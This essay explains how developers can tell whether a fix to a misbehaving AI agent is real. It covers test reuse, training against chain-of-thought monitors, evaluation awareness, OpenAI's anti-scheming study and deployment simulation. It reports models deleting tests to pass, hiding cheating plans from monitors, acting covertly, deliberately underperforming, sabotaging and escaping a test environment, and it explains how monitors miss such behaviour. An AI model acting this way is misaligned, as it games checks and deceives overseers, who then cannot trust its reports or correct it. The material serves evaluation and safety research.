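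If the first two attempts fail, the company has learned something about the flaw. Two failures have a probability of $0.14^2 = 0.0196$ if the flaw is easy and $0.63^2 = 0.3969$ if it is hard, so the flaw is now about 95 per cent likely to be hard. If the third attempt passes, the chance that the fix is superficial is

$$\frac{0.0196 \times 0.06 + 0.3969 \times 0.27}{0.0196 \times 0.86 + 0.3969 \times 0.37} = \frac{0.1083}{0.1637} \approx 66\%$$

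The company could then run a held-out test, one that played no part in making or choosing the fix. Suppose this test has the same error rate as the first and its errors are independent. A real fix passes again, but only 30 per cent of superficial fixes do. The 0.1083 for superficial fixes falls to 0.0325, while the 0.0554 for real fixes stays the same, so after a second pass there is a 37 per cent chance that the fix is superficial.

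| First pass at attempt | Chance that the flaw is hard, before this attempt | Chance that the fix is superficial, after the pass | After a second, independent pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | 82% | 50% | 23% |
| 3 | 95% | 66% | 37% |
| 4 | 99% | 71% | 43% |

The test is as informative at the third attempt as at the first. A pass lowers the chance that the fix is superficial from 55 to 27 per cent at the first attempt, and from 87 to 66 per cent at the third. The chance is higher at the third attempt only because two failures make it more likely that the flaw is hard to fix. If every attempt had the same known chance of success, the number of earlier failures wouldn't matter. A pass at any attempt would leave a 73 per cent chance of a superficial fix if the flaw were known to be hard, and 7 per cent if it were known to be easy.

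An outsider who knows only that the company kept trying until a fix passed should put the chance that the fix is superficial at 40 per cent. A company that reports its result should therefore also report how many attempts it made.

The answers also depend heavily on the test's error rate. If only 5 per cent of superficial fixes passed, a fix that passed at the first attempt would have about a 6 per cent chance of being superficial. If it first passed at the third attempt, the chance would be about 25 per cent. *Calibrating alignment evals* similarly points out that a 97 per cent pass rate means much less if the test's sensitivity (the share of faulty models it catches) is 60 per cent than if it is 99 per cent. The company could estimate its test's sensitivity by running it on model organisms, some of which it has deliberately given superficial fixes.

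### Choosing a fix and training on the test

The calculation assumes that the company makes each attempt without using the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why this matters with the example of a developer who has a list of training ideas, only 10 per cent of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Suppose the developer throws away each model that fails and starts again with another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore 50 per cent likely to be aligned.

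The developer could instead train the model with a penalty for failing the test. If a misaligned model could pass with only a small change to its weights, training will probably make that change, and the chance that the final model is aligned stays near 10 per cent. The post presents this as an intuition, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect the course of training. It compares the two methods to two ways of looking for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence works fairly well, but works badly if a poster has announced the sentence in advance, because people can look it up.

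If a company retrains its agent on the same jobs it failed, superficial fixes become more likely to pass. In the earlier example, they would then pass more than 30 per cent of the time. If they always passed, a pass at the first attempt would leave the chance of a superficial fix at 55 per cent, the same as before the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this, with a near-perfect score on blackmail tests that resembled its training.

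*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects that training on a test can also make the model better. In its notation, with $A$ for an aligned model and $T$ for a passed test,

$$\text{odds}(A \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)} \times \text{odds}(A)$$

Training on the test usually makes a pass weaker evidence of a real fix, but it may also raise the odds of a real fix before the test. Multiplying these two factors gives the odds after a pass. For the coding company's first attempt, a pass raises the probability of a real fix from 45 to 73 per cent. If training on the test made a pass worthless as evidence, the training alone would have to raise the probability to 73 per cent to do equally well. That is possible if the test is close to what the company wants, such as honest reports across many kinds of work, but much less likely if the test consists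 of forty Python projects.

The reply also questions whether each attempt is independent of the last. The same people usually think of all the ideas and share the same misconceptions, so each failure should lower the company's estimate of the next attempt's chance of success, as it did with the easy and hard flaws. The reply recommends using a good test to identify and abandon bad training methods, rather than trying ideas from the same list until something passes. But this takes spare attempts, and a company with two weeks may have only one or two.

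### Why a reused test loses value

A company can make a test unreliable without training on its questions, because each result influences what the company does next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, so the attributes could not predict the labels. They used half the records for training and kept the other half for testing, as a holdout set.

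The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label. As a precaution, it kept only those whose correlation was large enough and had the same sign in both the training and holdout sets. It then combined the 500 strongest in a simple formula for predicting the label. No formula could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent, but this one scored over 63 per cent on both sets. Because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes, the formula fitted chance patterns in that set. Cross-validation, which repeats the split in several different ways, would not have helped, since the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to score the formula.

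Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what the analyst learns from the holdout set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each score on the training and holdout sets. If the two scores are close, the analyst receives only the training score, as confirmation. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the holdout score with random noise added. In the experiment, this prevented the false result and still let the analyst find real patterns in data that had them. With $n$ holdout records, the method can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with $n$, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than about $n^2$. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this cap on overfitting as a limitation and proposes an alternative.

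A simpler result in the same paper applies more directly to patching. Suppose that a test, used once on a fix chosen without it, would mislead with probability $\beta$. If the company has already received $k$ bits of information from the test, it could have seen at most $2^k$ different sets of results, so the chance that the next result misleads is at most $2^k \beta$. After ten pass-or-fail results, that bound is $1{,}024\beta$. But to understand why jobs failed, an engineer must read their transcripts, which provide thousands of bits, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The company therefore needs some tests for diagnosis, which it can study freely, and others that return only a pass or a fail.

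These methods protect against learning the particular questions in a test, but they don't ensure that the questions are a fair sample of the situations that matter. If a test contains only Python projects, its score measures performance only on Python projects, even if the test is perfectly protected.

Reusing a test heavily also does less damage in practice than in the worst case. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* notes that machine-learning researchers usually overfit only a little when they try many versions against the same validation data. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found after about 150 attempts per fault also carried over to unseen benchmarks, though nobody could have shown that the improvement was real without those benchmarks.

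### Penalties for planning to cheat

Developers can also test a model by having a monitor, usually another model, search its chain of thought for plans to cheat. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effects of training a model against such a monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* summarises their finding that this training can produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour from the monitor, so the model cheats without visibly planning to.

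Some invented scores for the coding agent show why. An honest failure earns 0 points, a successful cheat earns 1, and the company subtracts 0.5 if the monitor finds a plan to cheat. Cheating openly then earns 0.5, still more than an honest failure, and cheating without a stated plan earns 1. The agent therefore scores highest by hiding its plan, and hidden cheating would still score higher than open cheating if the penalty were much larger.

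OpenAI suggested training only against monitors that see a model's output and not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can also make the reasoning look safer than the behaviour. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write its reasoning the same way. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training that rewards the answer reinforces the reasoning too. The paper offers two countermeasures that improved both monitoring and task performance compared with ordinary training.

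Misleading reasoning can appear even when nobody trains against a monitor. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), models rewarded only for their results on two kinds of mathematical task learned to write what looked like real reasoning, with correct steps, before giving an answer that exploited a flaw in the scoring. Training against a monitor made this happen sooner and more strongly. Adding a reward for mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the answer, kept the monitor accurate in all three test environments and prevented the cheating.

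The findings matter for patching because a company may unintentionally put pressure on a model's reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that a developer who uses a monitor to find and close loopholes in its training tasks may, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. Closing each loophole is a real improvement, but the loopholes that remain are those that models exploited without the monitor noticing. Korbak and colleagues also say that some forms of training on reasoning might improve alignment enough to be worth a small loss of monitorability.

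Current models also appear to be bad at hiding their reasoning on purpose. OpenAI tested whether models could control their chain of thought when asked, for instance by avoiding a certain word. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the success rates of more than 13 leading models ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent, and most were below 10. The same models controlled their final answers 37.8 to 69.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR" but wrote it several times, and continued even after noticing. These results make deliberate concealment less likely at present, but training can remove a telltale sentence without the model trying to hide anything.

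OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well monitors could read the affected models, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed reasoning in 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures when it noticed an earlier error of this kind in Opus 4.6.

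Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, mostly accepted OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused, but still worried about rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand graded attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those attempts, the model could learn to omit such statements without changing its general monitoring score. OpenAI would then lose evidence of misalignment. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3 per cent.

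The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. If the coding company leaves the agent's reasoning out of the fix, it can later use that reasoning as a held-out test. But if it penalises phrases such as "let's hack", it should not count their disappearance as evidence that the agent has stopped cheating.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

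After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. If the repaired agent finishes 3,000 jobs without deleting a test, the bound is 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 deletions in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean runs.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and the company chose the version before it saw the results. An agent that deletes tests in 0.1 per cent of jobs has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 jobs without a deletion. If the company tries 20 versions with that rate, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them deletes no tests in its 3,000 jobs. The company might release that version, believing it is better than the other 19.

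*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer may still have, say, a one in 3,000 chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each test query. From the highest values, they predict how much higher the maximum would be among many more queries.

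Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They found that for large $n$ it often follows a power law,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $e^{-8}$, or 0.03 per cent, and the worst in a thousand has one of $e^{-4}$, or 1.8 per cent. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The formula therefore predicts $e^{-2}$, or 14 per cent, for the worst query in ten thousand, and $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, for the worst in a hundred thousand. A test of a thousand queries with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

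Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all their settings for this task, the method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. They also varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

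The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt or customers find new uses for the model. It also assumes that the test is large enough to reveal the shape of the extreme tail, but ten values are few for estimating that shape. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, though popular models receive billions of queries a day. Most of their experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples per query.

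A patch can easily break the first assumption. If the company trains its agent on the jobs where the agent deleted tests most often, those jobs become unusually safe and no longer represent the worst jobs that customers will bring. The company would need new jobs for the forecast and would have to run each one perhaps a hundred times.

### Plans that rely on repeated correction

Developers will keep finding faults and patching them, so some researchers have tried to turn the cycle into a workable plan. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Samuel Bowman, who works on alignment at Anthropic, proposes that a developer check a model during training with many largely independent methods, including red teaming and tools that examine its internal activity. If one of them finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back as far as necessary in post-training, changes the training from there and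 tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release.

Bowman's plan depends on two claims: that the process will probably reach a model without warning signs after fairly few rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. He says he is not certain of either. To support them, he writes that researchers had found essentially no natural case of misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing before release. He also gives a modest example from Anthropic, which found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks and partly reduced the cheating by changing the training.

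He warns that each round puts some selection pressure on the tests. If a developer had excellent versions of all the methods he lists, he thinks it could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without seriously weakening them. With only two or three methods and bad luck, a handful of rounds could produce a dangerous model that passes. He therefore suggests adding new methods late in the process and asking a red team to build a misaligned model that gets past all the methods.

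Passing several tests is much stronger evidence of a real fix if the tests are independent. If a superficial fix passes each of six independent tests with probability 0.3, it passes all six less than once in a thousand times. Even for a flaw known to be hard to fix, six passes would leave less than a 1 per cent chance that the fix was superficial. But suppose that 5 per cent of superficial fixes share a trait that gets them past every test, such as an agent's habit of behaving well whenever a task looks artificial. The chance that the fix was superficial is then about 31 per cent, and more tests with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

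Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so an unnoticed flaw can pass to the next model, along with any tendency to leave it out of the reasoning. This supports a broader argument that small changes can accumulate until they defeat any fixed set of measures. If each update has a 2 per cent chance of adding a lasting flaw that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such flaw after 30 updates is about 45 per cent, even though every update passed. The argument holds only if the flaws persist through later training and the developer doesn't improve its tests fast enough to find them. Bowman's late additions are meant to help the tests keep up, but they do nothing about a flaw that an older model has already passed on.

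In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment, an engineer who had spent decades verifying computer chips and self-driving cars proposed that developers fix faults in a loop. The developer returns to the last checkpoint from before the fault, tries a better training method, and tests the result under heavy reinforcement learning, repeating these steps until the fix holds. Developers already retrain and retest, but this proposal adds a coverage map, a grid of the situations that the tests should include. For the coding agent, the grid might combine the kind of task, who asked for it and the right response. When a fault appears in one square, the developer adds tests for related squares and records any untested squares as a remaining risk.

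Rewinding removes the old patches, so the company can judge each new attempt by itself and avoid some of the drift. The attempts still aren't independent, because the company knows why the last one failed and may design the next one around the same test. The company also needs a checkpoint from before the fault arose, and its tests at the time may not have been good enough to identify one. It must also be willing and able to lose the training done since that checkpoint. Splitting a training run into phases and testing after each would reduce how far back it has to go.

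The proposal also requires faults to behave somewhat like bugs, which appear whenever the right situation arises. A coding agent that deletes tests because of a bad reward fits this fairly well. *When is misalignment just a bug* takes the same approach and excludes strategic deception, because a model that deceives on purpose may behave well in every square of the grid that the developer is known to test.

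## Can a test be trusted if the model knows it is being tested?

A model can mislead a tester by recognising the test and behaving differently during it, even without a long-term plan to deceive. Recognising tests in this way is called evaluation awareness. It is a particular problem for fixes, because retraining can lower a failure rate either by removing the fault or by making the model better at spotting tests.

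In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker recalls first seeing unprompted awareness of testing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of cases, the model wrote that the situation could be a test of whether it would depart from its goal. OpenAI's o3 later showed much stronger signs of this awareness.

### How researchers measure awareness

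The simplest way to detect whether a model knows it is being tested is to have a monitor search its chain of thought for remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", which o3 sometimes made.

A tester can also show a model a complete transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or real use. According to The Decoder, Needham and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, and worded the question five ways.

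Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it knows it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a probe that identifies activity associated with this awareness. The researchers then used the same signal to make open models more or less aware of a test and observed how their behaviour changed.

These methods can produce very different results for the same model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined GPT-5.2 by reading its reasoning and asking a separate copy to classify its transcripts. They also counted metagaming, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI define in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A coding agent is metagaming if it reasons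 about whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut, even if it hasn't concluded that the whole job is a test.

| What GPT-5.2 worked on | A copy classifies it as a test | GPT-5.2 writes that its alignment is under test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
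| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The mathematics test shows how a direct question can exaggerate the problem. The copy recognised nearly every transcript as a test, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style wording, but GPT-5.2 rarely considered the grading while it worked. A direct question can also miss awareness, because a model may answer it wrongly. In an example from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, o3 misjudged whether a question was part of its developers' oversight process.

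Reading the chain of thought misses whatever the model doesn't write down or writes in unfamiliar words. During its training, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight from outside the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this. The model also used "Redwood", apparently from Redwood Research, for nearly anything connected with AI safety or testing.

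Probes avoid the vocabulary problem but depend on the examples researchers train them on. If all the examples come from reasoning in which a model openly mentions a test, the probe may miss awareness that takes another form. It may also react to something that merely accompanies awareness, such as a story that sounds invented.

A model can become more aware of being tested without any safety training. During one stretch of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test runs in which it wrote about such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. This stretch trained abilities and included no alignment tasks. If a company continues such training while repairing a fault, the repaired model may recognise more tests for reasons unrelated to the repair.

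### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a fix that worked very well on its tests but was still hard to judge. OpenAI developed it with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. The researchers found few full examples of this in current models, so they measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

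Researchers trained versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini with a method called deliberative alignment, in which the models learned to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and they require a model to report violations and, if it can't comply, to refuse and alert someone. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The training also included ordinary requests so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

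To test whether the training generalised, the team used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently, with different methods and for different uses. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

The models also became more aware of tests. To estimate how much that mattered, the researchers edited the chain of thought and observed what the model did next. Covert actions increased when they removed statements that the model was being tested and decreased when they added them. This is good evidence that awareness affects behaviour, because the researchers varied it directly. The experiment gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect, since the model can still notice clues in the task after a sentence about the test is deleted.

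Some arithmetic gives a sense of how much awareness would have to explain. If a model recognises the test in a share $a$ of its runs, its overall rate of covert action is

$$R = a\,R_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose that o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and that the training changed only how often it recognised one. The share of runs in which it was unaware would then have had to shrink by a factor of 13/0.4, or about 32, for instance from 80 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If that share had fallen only to 40 per cent, awareness would explain a halving of the rate of covert action, and something else would have to explain a further sixteenfold reduction. So a moderate rise in awareness can't account for the result, but a large rise that didn't appear in the model's written reasoning could.

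The training reduced deception by less in a test closer to ordinary use. On conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't, deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because this test used a different method. It doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but names the model's awareness of being tested as one possible reason.

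The Decoder describes two further experiments on the fix. In one, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5" and then applied alignment training. The sabotage stopped, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In the other, they kept training a repaired model purely for performance, and deceptive actions increased again.

The results of o3's normal training are also hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late checkpoint from its reinforcement learning with the version OpenAI released, which had also received alignment training. In one test, an agent records measurements above a permitted limit and may falsify its logs to avoid a penalty. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2 per cent in the checkpoint to 0.7 per cent in the released version, and metagaming, or reasoning about the grader, fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned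 to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the grader while still taking it into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish these two explanations.

On a different test, o3 learned that a high score would have undesirable consequences, such as losing the abilities it had just shown. Metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of runs, and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. The model appeared to underperform partly because of those consequences, so a model that reasons more about a test doesn't always behave better in it.

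### Suppressing the internal signal

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic intervened in the model's internal activity to suppress signs of awareness. In its basic form, this kind of intervention takes the list of numbers $h$ that represents the model's activity at some point in the network and changes it to

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with recognising tests and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If misbehaviour then increases, awareness may have been holding it back. But any large disturbance can make a model behave oddly, so Anthropic used random directions as controls.

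In a forum thread by Ivanov, one participant suggested choosing controls that reduce the model's performance as much as suppressing its awareness of being tested does. This would help separate the effect of lost awareness from that of reduced intelligence. Another participant replied that Anthropic had not rerun all its alignment tests with awareness suppressed. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm all of Sonnet 4.5's scores. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite Sonnet 4.5 and o3 as models whose awareness had already influenced alignment test results.

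The method is most useful for judging a fix if the company applies it to both checkpoints. In an invented example, the unfixed coding agent deletes tests in 34 per cent of jobs normally and 38 per cent with awareness suppressed. The repaired agent's rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent when awareness is suppressed, but only to 3 per cent with random directions. Most of the apparent repair would then depend on the signal that the company suppressed. The remaining difference, 20 against 38 per cent, would still be a real improvement, though much smaller than the original test suggested.

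### Models that did worse on the test

A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, published on 3 November 2026, found that models behaved worse on a safety test than in comparable real situations. Most worries about test awareness assume the reverse, that a model behaves better when it knows somebody is watching. The news site Infobae reports that the study compared six models' behaviour on a test called "Respect warnings" with their behaviour in real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

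All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they also wrote that someone was evaluating them in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

Hsu and Arnesen found that the models' behaviour depended less on whether they noticed the test than on what they thought it was for. The models respected the warning in 46.1 per cent of attempts overall, compared with 61.3 per cent when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings and 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection.

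A warning such as "do not run this script on the live database" may reach an agent through a file or a tool's output, where an attacker would also hide instructions. An agent that thinks the examiner wants it to ignore such text will ignore the warning. It may be trying to behave well and failing because it has misunderstood what is being tested.

Hsu and Arnesen say they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. A similar gap could therefore arise even if the models were unaware of being tested. Test writers often choose hard cases, in which the warning blocks the only obvious way to finish, while a programmer's agent may usually have an easy alternative. The result about guesses doesn't depend on this matching, since it compares attempts within the test. But a warning that looks like an attack could cause both the wrong guess and the failure, so the 38.5-point difference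 may not be entirely due to the guess. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that six models are a small sample.

For checking fixes, the most useful finding may be OpenAI's report that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. Such a test could help a company judge which of two checkpoints respects warnings more often, even if it underestimates how often both do. The company should be more careful if the fix changed what the agent expects a test to be about. For example, an agent trained against prompt injection might misread more warnings as attacks in the test and appear to have become careless in general.

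### Simulating real use

Another approach is to build tests from real conversations, which contain fewer clues that give tests away. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next answer. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

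By all three measures in the earlier table, GPT-5.2 showed about as little awareness of being tested in the simulation as in real use. In that comparison, it continued conversations it had started. A different model might notice that the earlier answers don't sound like its own.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases. In the 13 cases where Williams and colleagues could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 12 times and the prompts 7 times. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would be unchanged from the previous model.

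The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. A developer who had just tried to fix this fault could have wrongly concluded from the prediction that it was almost gone. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, and say they have since corrected what they suspect was the main difference.

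A coding agent's work is harder to simulate than a chatbot's because the agent acts on files and networks. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues used another model to invent the results of the agent's actions. If the agent creates a file and an invented file listing two steps later omits it, the agent has a clue that the environment is artificial. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that such inconsistencies can reveal even a simulation built on real conversations.

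Williams and colleagues tried to make simulations harder to distinguish from real jobs by giving the simulating model a record of the original job, a copy of the code from the time, a collection of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. They then asked GPT-5.4 which of two continuations of the same job was real and which was simulated. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulation for the real one in 11.6 per cent of cases. With all of it, the figure was 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. This is encouraging, but OpenAI says that later generations of models may recognise environments that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

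Such a simulation can reveal problems before a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes one based on coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. In about one task in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Its predecessor did so considerably less often.

The simulation cannot cover uses that people haven't yet thought of. Like other tests of limited size, it will also probably miss very rare failures.

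### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the same kind of simulation to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Sify reports that Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI says in its safety overview that, overall, its alignment tests show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

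The same overview reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor. GPT-5.2 struggled to keep even a forbidden word out of its reasoning, but Astra has more control over what it writes there. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model sometimes avoided detection in adversarial tests while deliberately underperforming or carrying out specific acts of sabotage. Gizmodo adds that Astra was more likely than earlier models to change its written reasoning when it knew it was being graded.

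This makes a lower flag rate weaker evidence of better behaviour if the monitor needs the reasoning to recognise misbehaviour. Suppose Sol and Astra both misbehave in 0.4 per cent of tasks, but the monitor catches 80 per cent of Sol's cases and 40 per cent of Astra's. It would flag half as many of Astra's tasks, even though the two models misbehave equally often.

OpenAI's results do not establish that this happened. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests where researchers told Astra to evade the monitor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Many faults are also visible in what a model does. When Williams and colleagues hid the chain of thought from their grader in an experiment with public chat data, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor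 of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance. However, that experiment used older models in ordinary chats, and Astra's deliberate underperformance would be much harder to recognise from its actions alone.

A company can reduce this uncertainty by counting outcomes that need no interpretation. A program can compare the coding agent's test folder before and after each job and record every deletion, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. Judging whether the agent meant to mislead the programmer still requires examining its reasoning or other evidence.

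### Comparing two versions that both recognise the test

Suppose the coding company compares its unfixed agent with two retrained versions. The figures in this table are invented.

| Version | Runs in which it recognises the test | Deletes tests when it does | Deletes tests when it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed | 20% | 10% | 40% | 34% |
| Retraining that only raised awareness | 90% | 10% | 40% | 13% |
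| Retraining that reduced the habit | 20% | 3% | 12% | 10% |

Separating the runs by whether the agent recognised the test shows that one retrained version has changed only in how often it does so. The last column alone doesn't show this, because both kinds of retraining look successful there. The separation is imperfect because the runs the agent recognises as tests may contain more obvious clues or easier tasks than the others, and the measure of awareness may miss some cases.

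If both versions recognise nearly every run as a test, there are too few unaware runs to fill the fourth column. The company can still establish that the repair changed what the agent does when it recognises a test, provided that other training didn't cause the change. But it can't use this to calculate how often the agent will delete tests when customers use it. Hsu and Arnesen's result gives some reason to expect that the better version will still be better in real use, though the anti-scheming study suggests the improvement may be smaller there.

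The company can learn more by changing what the agent believes the test is for. It might present the same impossible repair with clues that it is testing speed, honesty or resistance to attack. If the repaired agent leaves the tests alone in all three cases, its good behaviour doesn't depend on guessing what the examiner wants. If it behaves well only when the clues suggest honesty, the company has learned that the fix is superficial without having to hide the test.

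Jobs based on real failures are also useful, as they were for the long-running model in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The coding company could collect the jobs in which its staff caught the agent deleting tests, keep some out of the retraining, and test both versions on those. Customers' jobs after release would then show whether the difference between the two versions was real.

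## Can looking inside the model, or a proof, settle the matter?

Two repaired versions of the coding agent may each delete tests in 1 per cent of impossible jobs but work differently internally. One may no longer have the tendency to delete tests, while the other still has it but has learned during retraining to suppress it in jobs of that kind. The second version could start deleting tests again when given an unusual job. Behavioural tests reveal this only if a tester tries such a job, so researchers also examine the computation that produces the behaviour. A proof would go further, because it covers every input of a stated kind, including those nobody has tried.

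### Probes and features

At each layer of its network, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called the token's activations. These change with the text, while the model's weights stay the same from job to job. A developer can record the activations, but a customer who only exchanges text with the model cannot.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one for lying, a researcher records the activations in some cases where the model lies and some where it is honest, and averages each group. If the averages are $m_L$ and $m_H$, the direction from lying to honesty is $d = m_H - m_L$, and new activations $h$ get the score

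$$s = \frac{(h - m_L)\cdot d}{d \cdot d}$$

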